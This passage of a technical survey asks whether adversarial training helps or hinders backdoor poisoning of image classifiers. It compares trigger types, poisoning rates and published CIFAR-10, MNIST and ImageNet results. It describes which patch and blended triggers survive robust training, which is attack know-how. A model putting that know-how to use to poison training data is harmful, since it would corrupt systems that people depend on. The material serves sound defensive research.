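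The objection that real attackers need not stay within the L-infinity bound is a stronger reason to doubt high scores than low ones. An attacker who can make any change can also make small ones, so a model that fails within the bound is also unsafe against an unrestricted attacker, but a model that passes is safe only against attackers who stay within it. Developers who want to know how a model will perform in use therefore also need to test other kinds of change. Reporting the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size, with the standard bound marked, would keep scores comparable with little extra work, but it would still cover only one kind of change.

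## Does adversarial training make backdoors easier or harder to plant?

Adversarial training teaches a model to keep its prediction when every pixel value changes slightly, and it can make backdoors either easier or harder to plant. In some experiments, it turned a trigger that rarely worked into one that nearly always did, while in others it removed the backdoor almost completely. The outcome depends on the trigger, the labels of the poisoned images and the perturbations used in training, though two of the results still contradict each other.

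### How the triggers differ

The simplest trigger is a small patch that overwrites a few pixels. Researchers call this attack BadNets. Gao and colleagues write the altered image as

x̃ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t

where t is the trigger pattern, m is a mask with ones where the patch goes and zeros elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. A 3 × 3 patch covers less than 1% of a CIFAR-10 image. It can turn a black pixel white, however, so it usually lies far outside the L-infinity box of 8/255. Under ordinary training, the size of the patch affects success more than the poisoning rate does, as Abad, Tajalli and colleagues found in *SoK* (2023) after training more than 11,000 backdoored models.

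A plain patch often works poorly in clean-label poisoning, because the network can recognise a frog by its ordinary features without learning the patch. The label-consistent attack makes those features harder to use by adversarially perturbing the poisoned images, with the help of a separately trained network, before adding the trigger. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) recommends a trigger with a mark in all four corners. Data augmentation, which alters training images at random, made a mark in one corner almost useless but helped the four-corner version. Fainter marks needed more poisoned images, failing with 75 (1.5% of the target class) but working with more than 300.

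Other triggers cover the whole image. A blended trigger mixes in a second picture, such as a drawing of Hello Kitty:

x̃ = (1 − α) x + α t

With α = 0.1, a pixel value of 0.2 blended with a pattern value of 0.9 becomes 0.27, a change of about 18/255. No value can change by more than α, which here is 25.5/255. WaNet warps the image slightly by shifting its pixels along a smooth field, without adding a pattern. The sinusoidal attack adds a faint wave pattern.

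### Patches that adversarial training helped

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained pairs of networks on the same poisoned images, one normally and one with PGD adversarial training. The trigger was a patch in the bottom-right corner, 3 × 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 × 21 on ImageNet. They used clean-label poisoning and did nothing to strengthen the trigger, because adversarially perturbing the poisoned images might have interfered with adversarial training.

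The poisoning rate was 5% of the training set, which is half of the target class when there are ten classes. A clean-label attacker could not reach 5% on ImageNet, because each class makes up only 0.1% of the training images. Poisoning half of an ImageNet class would poison 0.05% of the training set.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
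| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial, ε = 0.3 | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

The patch became more effective on all three datasets. On ImageNet, a trigger that had almost no effect on the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one about two-thirds of the time.

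The robust accuracy of 48.9% on CIFAR-10 is probably several points too high. Weng and colleagues measured it with five PGD steps of size 2, which cannot move a pixel value from one edge of the box to the other, a distance of 16. Stronger attacks lowered the accuracy of a similar CIFAR-10 network, trained by Mądry and colleagues, by about six points. The adversarially trained network is still more robust than the ordinary one, which already scores zero under the weak attack, so a stronger attack would have to remove nearly all of the 48.9% to close the gap. The backdoor's success rate does not depend on the number of PGD steps, because it is measured by adding the patch to test images and counting the network's answers.

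One reviewer for NeurIPS 2020, which published the study, criticized the small number of steps, and another called poisoning half of a class unrealistic. However, lower poisoning rates do not weaken the finding. The next table gives attack success for variants of the trigger, all with clean labels. The ImageNet poisoning rates must again be shares of the target class.

| Variant | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, adversarial |
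|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original patch, 5% poisoned | 64.1% | 99.9% | 3.9% | 65.4% |
| 2.5% poisoned | 30.8% | 95.4% | 1.6% | 46.6% |
| 1% poisoned | 15.2% | 88.9% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Patch of 2 × 2 pixels (ImageNet: 14 × 14) | 47.1% | 99.9% | 3.2% | 49.6% |
| Patch of one pixel (ImageNet: 7 × 7) | 31.1% | 69.8% | 3.7% | 18.2% |
| Patch in a random corner | 31.4% | 95.1% | 3.4% | 63.5% |
| Watermark | 84.2% | 90.9% | 13.4% | 46.8% |
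| No blue in a small region | 33.5% | 72.4% | 1.1% | 16.4% |

With 1% poisoning on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raises attack success by 74 points, twice as much as with 5%. One reason is that, at 1%, the attack succeeds less often on a network trained normally, so its success rate has more room to rise. The smallest rise is for the watermark trigger on CIFAR-10, which already worked well on the normally trained network.

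### Checks on other kinds of robust training

Weng and colleagues repeated the comparison with other training settings. With ten PGD steps on CIFAR-10, attack success was 100% at both ε = 8/255 and ε = 16/255. On ImageNet, the same settings gave 72.1% and 70.2%. On MNIST, success rose from 37.7% at ε = 0.15 to 67.2% at ε = 0.3, but using 20 training steps instead of ten lowered it to 57.7%.

For the MNIST network trained at ε = 0.3 with ten steps, the main results give a clean accuracy of 98.8%, but the supplement gives 93.4%. The lower figure looks like a copying error because it matches the robust accuracy. The attack success is the same in both.

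The direction of the effect also held for other perturbations and for larger networks.

| Change to the training | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, robust | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM instead of PGD | 64.1% | 83.7% | 3.9% | 18.8% |
| L2 bound instead of L-infinity | 64.1% | 99.9% | 3.9% | 54.1% |
| Twice as many filters per layer | 52.6% | 99.8% | 16.8% | 68.5% |

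FGSM training produced the smallest increases. Its networks may also be the least robust of the three. Weng and colleagues tested them only with FGSM, which is known to miss most adversarial examples when one-step training has collapsed, so their tests could have failed to detect this weakness.

Certified training, which keeps a network's interval bounds narrow, also raised the attack success rate, as PGD training did. With 5% poisoning on MNIST, the rate rose from 36.3% to 92.4%. On CIFAR-10, where Weng and colleagues had to lower the poisoning rate to 0.5% to see a difference, it rose from 81.8% to 100%. The certified CIFAR-10 network was provably robust on 25.8% of the test images. The backdoor does not contradict those proofs, because they cover only changes inside the L-infinity box.

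However, robustness and attack success do not always rise together. Weng and colleagues also tested denoising layers, which are meant to remove adversarial noise from a network's internal signals. A CIFAR-10 network with these layers but no adversarial training had a robust accuracy of zero, yet the patch succeeded 99.6% of the time. An MNIST network with both denoising layers and adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 90.6%, but the patch succeeded only 20.8% of the time, barely more than the 17.2% for the ordinary network. Something other than robust accuracy must therefore affect how readily a network learns the patch.

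The NeurIPS meta-review suggested that robust models rely on different features from ordinary ones, and so are more likely to learn a trigger that appears consistently with one class. This is a narrower explanation of the results than a general trade-off between two kinds of robustness. It fits clean-label patches well but doesn't cover faint patterns or wrong labels.

Another early study, *Exposing Backdoors in Robust Machine Learning Models* (2020), planted local and spread-out triggers in robustly trained models on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The attacks succeeded 96% of the time on average. This confirms that robust training does not prevent backdoors, but the average covers only robust models, so it cannot show whether the training made the attack easier.

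### Patches at larger training bounds

Gao and colleagues suspected that Weng and colleagues had tested too few kinds of perturbation. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ε from 4/255 to 16/255. They added the clean-label checkerboard trigger described earlier to 250 images, or 0.5% of the training set.

As ε rose to 12/255, attack success rose to 100% and clean accuracy fell to about 80%. At 16/255, attack success dropped to nearly zero, and clean accuracy was about 70%, compared with 94.8% for ordinary training. Gao and colleagues concluded that the trade-off described by Weng and colleagues holds only up to a certain ε.

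The rise in attack success up to 12/255 supports that trade-off less strongly than it seems to, because it only compares adversarially trained networks with each other. Ordinary training on the same poisoned data already gave an attack success of 100%, so adversarial training could not have raised it. The experiment does show that L-infinity training at 12/255, well above the standard bound, can leave a patch backdoor fully intact.

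### Whole-image triggers

L-infinity training worked much better against triggers that cover the whole image. The blended Hello Kitty pattern, with dirty labels and 5% poisoning, succeeded 98.47% of the time on an ordinary network. Adversarial training at only 4/255 lowered the success rate to 4.56% and clean accuracy from 94.50% to 87.17%. WaNet was fragile against every kind of adversarial training that Gao and colleagues tried.

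In the 2023 journal version of the study, Gao and colleagues varied the strength α of the blended pattern. Adversarial training at ε = 8/255 almost eliminated the backdoor for α up to 0.15 and greatly weakened it at α = 0.2. Removing the sinusoidal trigger required a larger ε of 12/255, which left a clean accuracy of about 78%.

Adversarial training can defeat a backdoor trigger that exceeds the perturbation bound used in training. Training with a bound of 4/255 defeated a blended trigger at α = 0.1, although blending at that strength can change a pixel value by up to 25.5/255, more than six times the bound.

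### Moving pixels instead of changing their values

Spatial adversarial training searches for small pixel displacements that raise the loss and trains on the distorted images. Its budget limits how much the transformation may distort the image. With a budget of 0.025, Gao and colleagues cut the success rate of the clean-label patch attack from 100% to about 3%, with a clean accuracy of 84%. Spatial training also stopped the label-consistent attack. Gao and colleagues suspect that the displacements break up the patch, so it never appears in a stable form during training.

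Spatial training did little against the blended trigger, lowering attack success only to about 80%. Each method therefore works against triggers that the other fails to stop.

Random distortions take much less compute than adversarial ones, so Gao and colleagues trained networks with random noise or random displacements to see whether these work as well. The table pairs settings that give about the same clean accuracy.

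| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Ordinary | 94.82% | 100.00% |
| Patch | Adversarial displacements | 84.21% | 3.03% |
| Patch | Random displacements | 83.68% | 44.98% |
| Blended | Ordinary | 94.50% | 98.47% |
| Blended | Adversarial noise, ε = 4/255 | 87.17% | 4.56% |
| Blended | Random noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 86.92% | 56.86% |

Random distortions weaken both backdoors, but adversarial ones weaken them far more for the same loss of accuracy. Doubling the random noise cut the blended trigger's success rate to 12.5%, with clean accuracy at 79%. In the journal version, Gao and colleagues also tried mixup and cutmix, which combine pairs of training images. These methods weakened clean-label patches but had little effect on dirty-label ones.

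### Combining the two methods

A defender usually doesn't know what the trigger looks like, so Gao and colleagues combined a spatial budget of 0.025 with L-infinity training at 2/255 and tested the combination on seven triggers. The poisoning rate for patches was 1% on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on CIFAR-100. For whole-image triggers it was 5% on CIFAR-10 and 3% or 5% on CIFAR-100. All the patches except the label-consistent one now had dirty labels.

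| Dataset | Training | Mean clean accuracy | Mean attack success | Highest attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.41% | 97.24% | 100.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | Combined | 81.60% | 2.44% | 5.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 75.89% | 97.85% | 99.91% |
| CIFAR-100 | Combined | 56.18% | 5.46% | 22.88% |

This lowers clean accuracy by about 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100. For the journal version, Gao and colleagues raised both budgets and replaced a fifth of each adversarial perturbation with a random one, because a small random share had improved clean accuracy without helping the attacker. On CIFAR-10, all triggers except the sinusoidal one then succeeded less than 10% of the time. When the attacker poisoned 5% or 10% of the images with dirty-label patches, the combination weakened the backdoor but did not remove it.

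Gao and colleagues reported clean accuracy and attack success but not robust accuracy, and they trained with an L-infinity bound of 2/255, a quarter of the standard 8/255. A network trained this way may be much easier to fool with ordinary adversarial examples than the models on RobustBench, which matters to anyone who wants a model that is both robust and free of backdoors.

The other limit is the strength of the attack. Gao and colleagues designed an adaptive attack that selects its poison to account for adversarial training, and it succeeded less than 3% of the time against L-infinity training at 8/255. But the same attack reached only 49% against ordinary training, where a plain checkerboard trigger reached 100%, so its failure is weak evidence about what a better adaptive attack could do.

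*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) adapts adversarial training to data poisoning and reports successful defences against various poisoning attacks. But Gao and colleagues considered the method's performance against backdoors unsatisfactory.

### A trigger inside the training box

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) gives the clearest case of adversarial training preventing a backdoor. Manoj and Blum put a faint "X" in the top-left corner of MNIST digits and relabelled the images as the target digit. The X changed no pixel value by more than 0.3, the same as the ε used in training. They trained a small convolutional network with 40 PGD steps per image. The table gives the results for the target digit 0.

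| Share of training images poisoned | 0% | 5% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, ordinary training | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attack success, adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| Training error, ordinary training | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Training error, adversarial training | 2% | 7% | 17% | 22% | 33% |

The other nine target digits gave similar results, and attack success never exceeded 6%. The ordinary network learned the same X perfectly, so the trigger was not too faint to learn.

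The adversarially trained network's training error is always two or three percentage points higher than the share of poisoned images, so the network evidently learned almost none of the false labels. A poisoned 3 is labelled 0, but it lies inside the box around the original 3, where adversarial training teaches the network to output 3. The network cannot fit both labels, and the correctly labelled images are in the majority.

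Manoj and Blum trained for only two passes through the data, and MNIST is a much easier problem than CIFAR-10. Still, the effect is large and consistent across ten targets and four poisoning rates.

### Why the studies disagree

The next table sets the main results side by side.

| Study | Dataset | Labels | Trigger | Poisoning rate | Training ε | Success, ordinary | Success, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
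| Weng and colleagues | MNIST | Clean | 3 × 3 patch | 5% | 0.3 | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| Weng and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Clean | 3 × 3 patch | 1% | 8/255 | 15.2% | 88.9% |
| Weng and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Clean | 3 × 3 patch | 5% | 8/255 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| Weng and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Clean | 3 × 3 patch | 5% | 16/255 | 64.1% | 100% |
| Weng and colleagues | ImageNet | Clean | 21 × 21 patch | Half of target class | 8/255 | 3.9% | 65.4% |
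| Gao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Clean | 3 × 3 patch | 0.5% | 12/255 | 100% | 100% |
| Gao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Clean | 3 × 3 patch | 0.5% | 16/255 | 100% | Near 0% |
| Gao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Dirty | Blended, α = 0.1 | 5% | 4/255 | 98.5% | 4.6% |
| Manoj and Blum | MNIST | Dirty | Faint X, at most 0.3 | 5% to 30% | 0.3 | 100% | 0% to 6% |

In the table, adversarial training helps the attacker only with clean labels, and both dirty-label attacks fail. But L-infinity training by itself did not stop dirty-label patches when Gao and colleagues tested it, so the failures in the table should not be attributed to dirty labels. The size of the change to each pixel value better distinguishes the attacks that work from those that fail. Patches that change a few pixels by a large amount tend to survive L-infinity training, while patterns that change pixels by a small amount tend not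 to.

The two studies also started from different baselines. Weng and colleagues' clean-label patch often failed on an ordinary network, so adversarial training could make it more effective. Gao and colleagues' checkerboard never failed on an ordinary network, even though they poisoned a tenth as many images. The choice of network probably explains some of this difference. In Weng and colleagues' certified-training experiment, which used a different network, a patch with 0.5% poisoning succeeded 81.8% of the time under ordinary training, compared with 15.2% on their usual network with 1% poisoning. Whether adversarial training makes a backdoor easier to plant therefore depends on how well the attack already works under ordinary training.

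The results at ε = 16/255 are the most difficult to reconcile. Both studies used clean-label 3 × 3 patches on CIFAR-10, but attack success was 100% for Weng and colleagues and near zero for Gao and colleagues. The most obvious difference is the poisoning rate, which was 50% of the target class in the first study and 5% in the second. A patch that appears on half of a class's images may help the network classify them even when heavy perturbations hide most of the object, but a patch on 5% of them helps little. The networks and patch patterns also differed, and Gao and colleagues used random cropping, which can cut off a patch in a corner.

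No experiment has isolated any of these explanations. With certified training, the attack success rate was 100% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, so a low poisoning rate does not always protect a robust network. A direct test would be to train one network at 16/255 and vary only the poisoning rate, from 0.5% to 5%.

The watermark trigger is another exception. It resembles a blended trigger, but adversarial training at 8/255 raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 84.2% to 90.9%, while training at 4/255 nearly eliminated the success of the blended Hello Kitty trigger. The watermark attack used clean labels rather than the dirty labels used with Hello Kitty, and the watermark may have been more visible.

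Even without adversarial training, making a trigger more visible can weaken the attack. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) proves that, in regularised linear models, attack success peaks at a certain strength of the training trigger and then declines. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned images so easy to classify that they may have less influence on the model. Studies that use triggers of different strengths may therefore get different results for reasons unrelated to robustness.

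### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has not settled the disagreement. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built an invisible clean-label trigger from an adversarial perturbation that carries features of the target class. On four convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, the trigger survived most attempts to remove it by fine-tuning (training the finished model a little further). These defences were applied after training, so the results do not show whether adversarial training from the start would keep the trigger out. The trigger would be a useful test of this because it changes each pixel value only slightly, like the faint X, but a poisoned bird image keeps the label "bird" and so avoids the contradiction that made the X fail.

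*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) reprints Manoj and Blum's MNIST results, so it does not independently confirm them.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns transformers. The most robust ImageNet models are now transformers, but every network in the comparison table is convolutional. Xu and colleagues planted their trigger in several vision transformers, with success rates from 89% to almost 100%, but used standard rather than adversarial training. Results from convolutional networks may not carry over to transformers. According to *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026), backdoor defences that work well on convolutional models do much worse on transformers. An experiment like Weng and colleagues', using both patches and faint patterns on a robust Swin or ConvNeXt model, would show whether the effect still exists in the models that now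 lead the rankings.

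## Why can a model resist small perturbations and still obey a trigger?

A trigger that changes no pixel value by more than ε is one of the perturbations that robust accuracy covers, so it cannot succeed on an image for which the model is truly robust, no matter how the attacker poisoned the training data. Most triggers make larger changes, though, and robust accuracy does not cover those. Adversarial training can even make a network rely more on a large trigger, because it discourages the network from using weaker cues.

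### The limit for triggers inside the box

Only test images outside the target class count towards the attack success rate. Let x be such an image and T(x) the same image with the trigger added.

1. If the trigger changes no pixel value by more than ε, T(x) lies in the box around x.
2. If the model is robust on x, it gives the correct label everywhere in that box, including at T(x).
3. The correct label is not the target class, so the trigger fails on x.

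The trigger can therefore succeed only on images for which the model is not robust:

attack success rate ≤ 1 − true robust accuracy

Both figures are shares of the test images outside the target class. CIFAR-10 has 9,000 of these for any target. If the model is robust on 70% of them (6,300), a trigger inside the box can succeed on at most the other 2,700, or 30%. Published robust accuracies include the target class, which can shift the limit slightly. For example, a model that is robust on 70% of all 10,000 test images might be robust on all 1,000 in the target class but only 6,000 of the other 9,000, which would raise the limit to 33%.

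A trigger reaches the limit only if the same pattern fools the model on every non-robust image and always produces the target class. Manoj and Blum tested a faint X added to MNIST digits. With 30% of the training images poisoned, their adversarially trained network misclassified 19% of the test digits under PGD, but the X succeeded on only 5%. The ordinary network misclassified every digit under PGD, so the limit was 100%, and the X reached it.

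The limit on how often a trigger inside the box can succeed is one minus the true robust accuracy. An attack can only overestimate that accuracy, so subtracting a measured figure from one gives a limit that is too low. If AutoAttack leaves a model with 70% accuracy but the true value is 62%, a trigger inside the box could succeed on 38% of images, not 30%. Certified accuracy is never higher than the true robust accuracy, so subtracting it from one gives a proven limit. De Palma's certified network at 8/255 has a certified accuracy of 35.5%, which proves a limit of about 64.5%. The verifier certified no images for De Palma's adversarially trained network at the same bound, so that network has no proven limit.

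The argument also depends on worst-case robustness. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) note that a model can't seem to both resist all perturbations of a given small size and reliably obey a trigger of that size. They avoid this contradiction by assuming only that most small perturbations leave the prediction unchanged. A model can meet that weaker condition and still have a working trigger within the L-infinity bound, because an image has thousands of pixel values and a random perturbation almost never resembles the trigger. Testing a model with random noise therefore doesn't bound the effect of a trigger.

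### How large common triggers are

A patch overwrites pixels, so it can change a pixel value by as much as 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose an attacker puts a black-and-white checkerboard on a plain area of brightness v. The black squares change their pixels by v and the white squares by 1 − v. One of these changes is always at least 0.5, about 16 times the usual bound of 8/255. Shrinking the patch to a single pixel makes it harder to see but does not bring it within this bound.

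For a blended trigger, the change is

x̃ − x = α (t − x)

Blending a trigger pattern into an image with weight α changes each pixel by α times the difference between the two. Abad and colleagues show that this change never exceeds α, so a blend is guaranteed to stay within the 8/255 limit only if α is at most about 0.031. A stronger blend can still fit if the pattern resembles the image closely enough, which at α = 0.1 means differing by no more than 0.31 at every pixel.

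| Trigger | Largest possible change | Sure to fit inside 8/255? |
|---|---|---|
| Patch of any size | 255/255 | No |
| Removing blue from a small region | 255/255 | No |
| Blend, α = 0.031 | 8/255 | Yes |
| Blend, α = 0.1 | 25.5/255 | No |
| Blend, α = 0.2 | 51/255 | No |
| Warp | No general limit below 255/255 | No |

How much a warp changes pixel values depends on how sharp the edges in the image are. The L-infinity bound also varies between datasets. The usual MNIST bound of 0.3 covers every blended trigger with α up to 0.3, almost ten times the largest α guaranteed to fit within the usual CIFAR-10 bound.

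A trigger that exceeds the training bound may or may not work. The blended triggers that Gao and colleagues removed and the patch triggers that survived all exceeded it, so the limit above does not explain why some triggers survived and others did not.

### Robust and non-robust features

In this literature, a feature is any cue that helps a classifier tell the classes apart. A robust feature still helps after the worst change the attacker is allowed to make. A non-robust feature helps on ordinary images, but an attacker can cancel or reverse it while staying within the L-infinity limit.

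Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, analyse the difference in a version of the cat-and-dog problem of Tsipras and others. Each feature is a number that averages μ for cats and −μ for dogs, with the same amount of noise in every feature. A linear classifier that gives a feature the weight w gains w·μ from it on average. An attacker who can move the feature by ε takes away w·ε, which leaves

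net gain = w (μ − ε)

Ordinary training therefore sets weights in proportion to μ, while adversarial training sets them in proportion to μ − ε, or to zero if ε is larger than μ. If the animal's shape has μ = 1, each of thousands of weak signals has μ = 0.03, and ε is 0.06, adversarial training reduces the shape's weight by 6% and sets the weak signals' weights to zero.

The same calculation suggests that a trigger can survive adversarial training only if it changes some values by more than 2ε. The averages for cats and dogs are 2μ apart, and the attacker can close a gap of up to 2ε by moving each class towards the other by up to ε. In the same way, the training attack can remove part of a trigger from the poisoned images and add part of it to the clean ones. If the trigger changes every value by 2ε or less, these changes can cancel the difference it makes, so it no longer distinguishes the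 two kinds of image.

A patch pixel that differs from its surroundings by 0.5 easily survives training at 8/255, which closes a gap of 0.06 and leaves 0.44. For the blend at α = 0.1, if the pattern and the image typically differ by 0.3, the trigger changes a typical value by 0.03, and training at only 4/255 closes a gap of 0.031. This would explain why adversarial training can remove a trigger whose largest changes are several times ε. The calculation is rough because networks are not linear and some pixels change by more than the typical amount.

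Ordinary networks use non-robust features, and Ilyas and others found in 2019 that such features are enough to train a working classifier. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) builds on this result. Adversarial training forces a network to do without most non-robust features. If the attacker has put a patch on many images of one class, the patch is then one of the few reliable cues left.

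An experiment with no attacker illustrates this. Shah and others joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, so that either half was enough to identify the class. Normally trained networks used only the digit. When the digits were replaced at random, a ResNet-50 fell to 48.9% accuracy, no better than guessing between two classes. Adversarial training with ε = 0.3 over the whole picture left accuracy at 49.2%. A change of 0.3 ruins most of a photograph's information but leaves a black-and-white digit readable, so the training made the photograph the less reliable half. Tao and colleagues instead let the training attack change the digit without limit and the photograph not at all. The network then learned the photograph and scored 88.6%. Whether adversarial training removes a cue depends on whether the training attack can destroy it.

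### The evidence from saliency maps

Weng and colleagues gave the same explanation for their finding that adversarial training made clean-label patches more effective. They compared saliency maps for one clean and one poisoned ImageNet image. These maps mark the pixels where a small change would affect the prediction most. The adversarially trained network relied more on features that people would recognise. A patch provides such a feature, and the attacker has linked it to the target class.

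This is thin evidence for a general cause. One NeurIPS reviewer of Weng and colleagues' paper called the explanation too weak because it rested on a single image example, and asked for a more formal analysis of the effect's cause. Another accepted that the effect was real but also wanted its cause explored further. The meta-reviewer objected that the evidence supports only a change of features, not a general trade-off.

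This objection matters because the two claims lead to different predictions. If adversarial robustness and backdoor robustness were generally at odds, raising one should lower the other for every trigger. If adversarial training instead changes which features the model relies on, it should make faint triggers ineffective and bold ones more effective. Results with the blended triggers of Gao and colleagues and the faint X of Manoj and Blum support the second prediction.

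Weng and colleagues describe their channel trigger, which removes the blue from a small region and is hardly noticeable to people, as a non-robust feature. Adversarial training more than doubled its success rate on CIFAR-10, which seems to contradict the feature explanation. The result fits the explanation if "robust" refers to the L-infinity bound and not to human vision. Removing blue can change a pixel's blue value by far more than 8/255, so the training attack cannot undo it.

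### What adversarial training guarantees on poisoned data

In 2021, Tao and colleagues proved a guarantee for training images that an attacker has altered within the box. They studied delusive attacks, which keep the correct labels and aim to ruin the model's accuracy on ordinary images. Write D for the original data and D̂ for the altered data. For any classifier f,

ordinary loss of f on D ≤ worst-case loss of f on D̂

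If an attacker changes each pixel of an image by at most ε, the original lies in the ε-box around the altered version. The worst-case loss in that box is therefore at least as high as the loss on the original. Adversarial training lowers this worst-case loss and so also limits the loss on the original.

The effect is large in practice. The table shows a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after an attacker altered every training image by up to 8/255.

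| Change to the training images | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | PGD training at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 94.26% | 85.18% |
| Perturbation towards another class | 15.70% | 17.32% | 84.18% |
| One adversarial pattern per class | 9.40% | 10.52% | 86.37% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.12% | 27.56% | 84.57% |
| Perturbation towards the correct class | 61.35% | 63.36% | 86.74% |

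The random patterns most resemble a backdoor trigger, since all images of a class share the same faint pattern. The ordinary network apparently learned only these patterns, so it did no better than chance on clean photographs. The adversarially trained network lost less than a point of accuracy. In a separate test under the L2 norm, the attacker's perturbation bound was 0.5, and adversarial training with a bound of about 0.1 was enough to counter much of the damage from random patterns. This fits the finding that adversarial training can remove triggers larger than its own bound.

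The theorem has three restrictions that matter for backdoors. It assumes correct labels, so it does not cover dirty-label poisoning. It also assumes that the attacker stays within the training ε, so it does not cover patches. Finally, it bounds the loss only on clean images, and a successful backdoor leaves accuracy on those images intact. The experiment likewise measured accuracy on clean images, not how often a pattern could force a chosen label.

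Poisoned data can also lower robustness while clean accuracy rises. The last row of the table is a hint of this, since PGD training gave a higher clean accuracy on those altered images than on the originals. In 2022, Tao and colleagues used a similar "hypocritical" perturbation, which makes each training image easier to classify. They trained a slightly robust network at 2/255, then changed every CIFAR-10 training image by up to 8/255 in the direction that lowered that network's loss. Training a ResNet-18 on these images with PGD at 8/255, instead of on unaltered data, raised its clean accuracy from 82.17% to 88.07% but lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.99% to 35.44%.

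The linear example shows why this works. The attacker raises each feature's average from μ to μ + ε. Adversarial training subtracts ε, which leaves μ, so the classifier ends up with the same weights as after ordinary training. A random pattern has no natural signal, so subtracting ε leaves nothing.

Training with a larger ε restores the robustness, and Tao and colleagues prove that 2ε is always enough. A test image can be up to ε away from the original, which can be up to ε away from its poisoned version, so the box of size 2ε around the poisoned version covers both steps. In their experiments, training at 14/255 brought accuracy under AutoAttack back to 48.63%, with a clean accuracy of 80.00%.

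Lower robust accuracy raises the limit on how often a trigger inside the L-infinity box can succeed. When robust accuracy falls from 47% to 35%, the limit rises from about 53% to 65%. An attacker who poisons only a few images probably could not cause such a fall. Tao and colleagues produced it by altering the whole training set. When they left 80% of the images clean, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 50.56%, almost the same as the 50.63% for unaltered data.

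### Excess capacity

Manoj and Blum explain backdoors by the capacity a model has left over after learning its task. Suppose the top-left pixel is black in every ordinary image. A linear classifier can then give this pixel any weight without changing its predictions on those images. An attacker who turns the pixel white in a few training images and relabels them can make the classifier learn a weight large enough for a white pixel to determine its prediction.

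The memorization capacity of a type of model is the number of separate sets of unusual inputs that it can label in any way while still classifying all ordinary data correctly. For linear classifiers on images with d pixel values, the capacity is at least d − s if the ordinary images vary in only s independent directions. With 784 values and 600 directions, for example, it is at least 184. If the ordinary images fill the whole space, the capacity can be zero, because any change to the classifier would alter its answer on some of them.

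Manoj and Blum prove that a dirty-label backdoor is possible if and only if the model can memorise at least one set of triggered images. The number of poisoned images the attacker needs does not grow with the number of clean ones, so their share of the training set can be tiny. If there are enough unused directions, a random pattern works as a trigger, so the attacker does not need to know the data. Similarly, *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) finds that, in its models, the most damaging trigger lies in the direction in which the ordinary data vary least.

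Adversarial training reduces this freedom. Manoj and Blum define the robust loss as the share of images on which at least one allowed trigger causes an error. As with the faint X, a model cannot fit both the poisoned labels and the clean ones, so the robust loss on the training set cannot be low if enough images are poisoned. If this loss is low and there is enough data, the model also resists the trigger on new images.

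Their MNIST experiment followed this pattern. The adversarially trained network's robust loss on the training set was 9% with no poisoned data, 13% when 5% of the training set was poisoned, 24% at 15%, 27% at 20% and 41% at 30%.

The theorem assumes that the learner knows the set of possible triggers and can minimise the robust loss over all of them. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that all existing defences depend on assumptions, stated or not. L-infinity adversarial training assumes that the trigger changes each pixel only slightly. It constrains the model's predictions only within that range around each training image, and images with patch triggers fall outside it.

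Capacity determines whether a backdoor is possible, but not how strong the trigger must be. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, derive this for a single artificial neuron under ordinary training with dirty labels. If a share π of one class carries the trigger, the strength α that the attacker needs grows as π falls:

- α ∝ π^(−1/2) if the model's features are fixed in advance;
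- α ∝ π^(−1/4) if the model learns its features from the data, as neural networks usually do.

If the attacker poisons one hundredth as many images, the trigger must be ten times stronger in the first case but only about 3.2 times stronger in the second. For example, if a pattern of 8/255 were just strong enough at a poisoning rate of 5%, the attacker would need about 80/255 in the first case or 25/255 in the second at a rate of 0.05%. Both are outside the usual L-infinity box. In experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks that learn features needed a weaker trigger at every poisoning rate. The theory does not cover adversarial training, which might change both exponents.

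### Trigger shape, labels and ε

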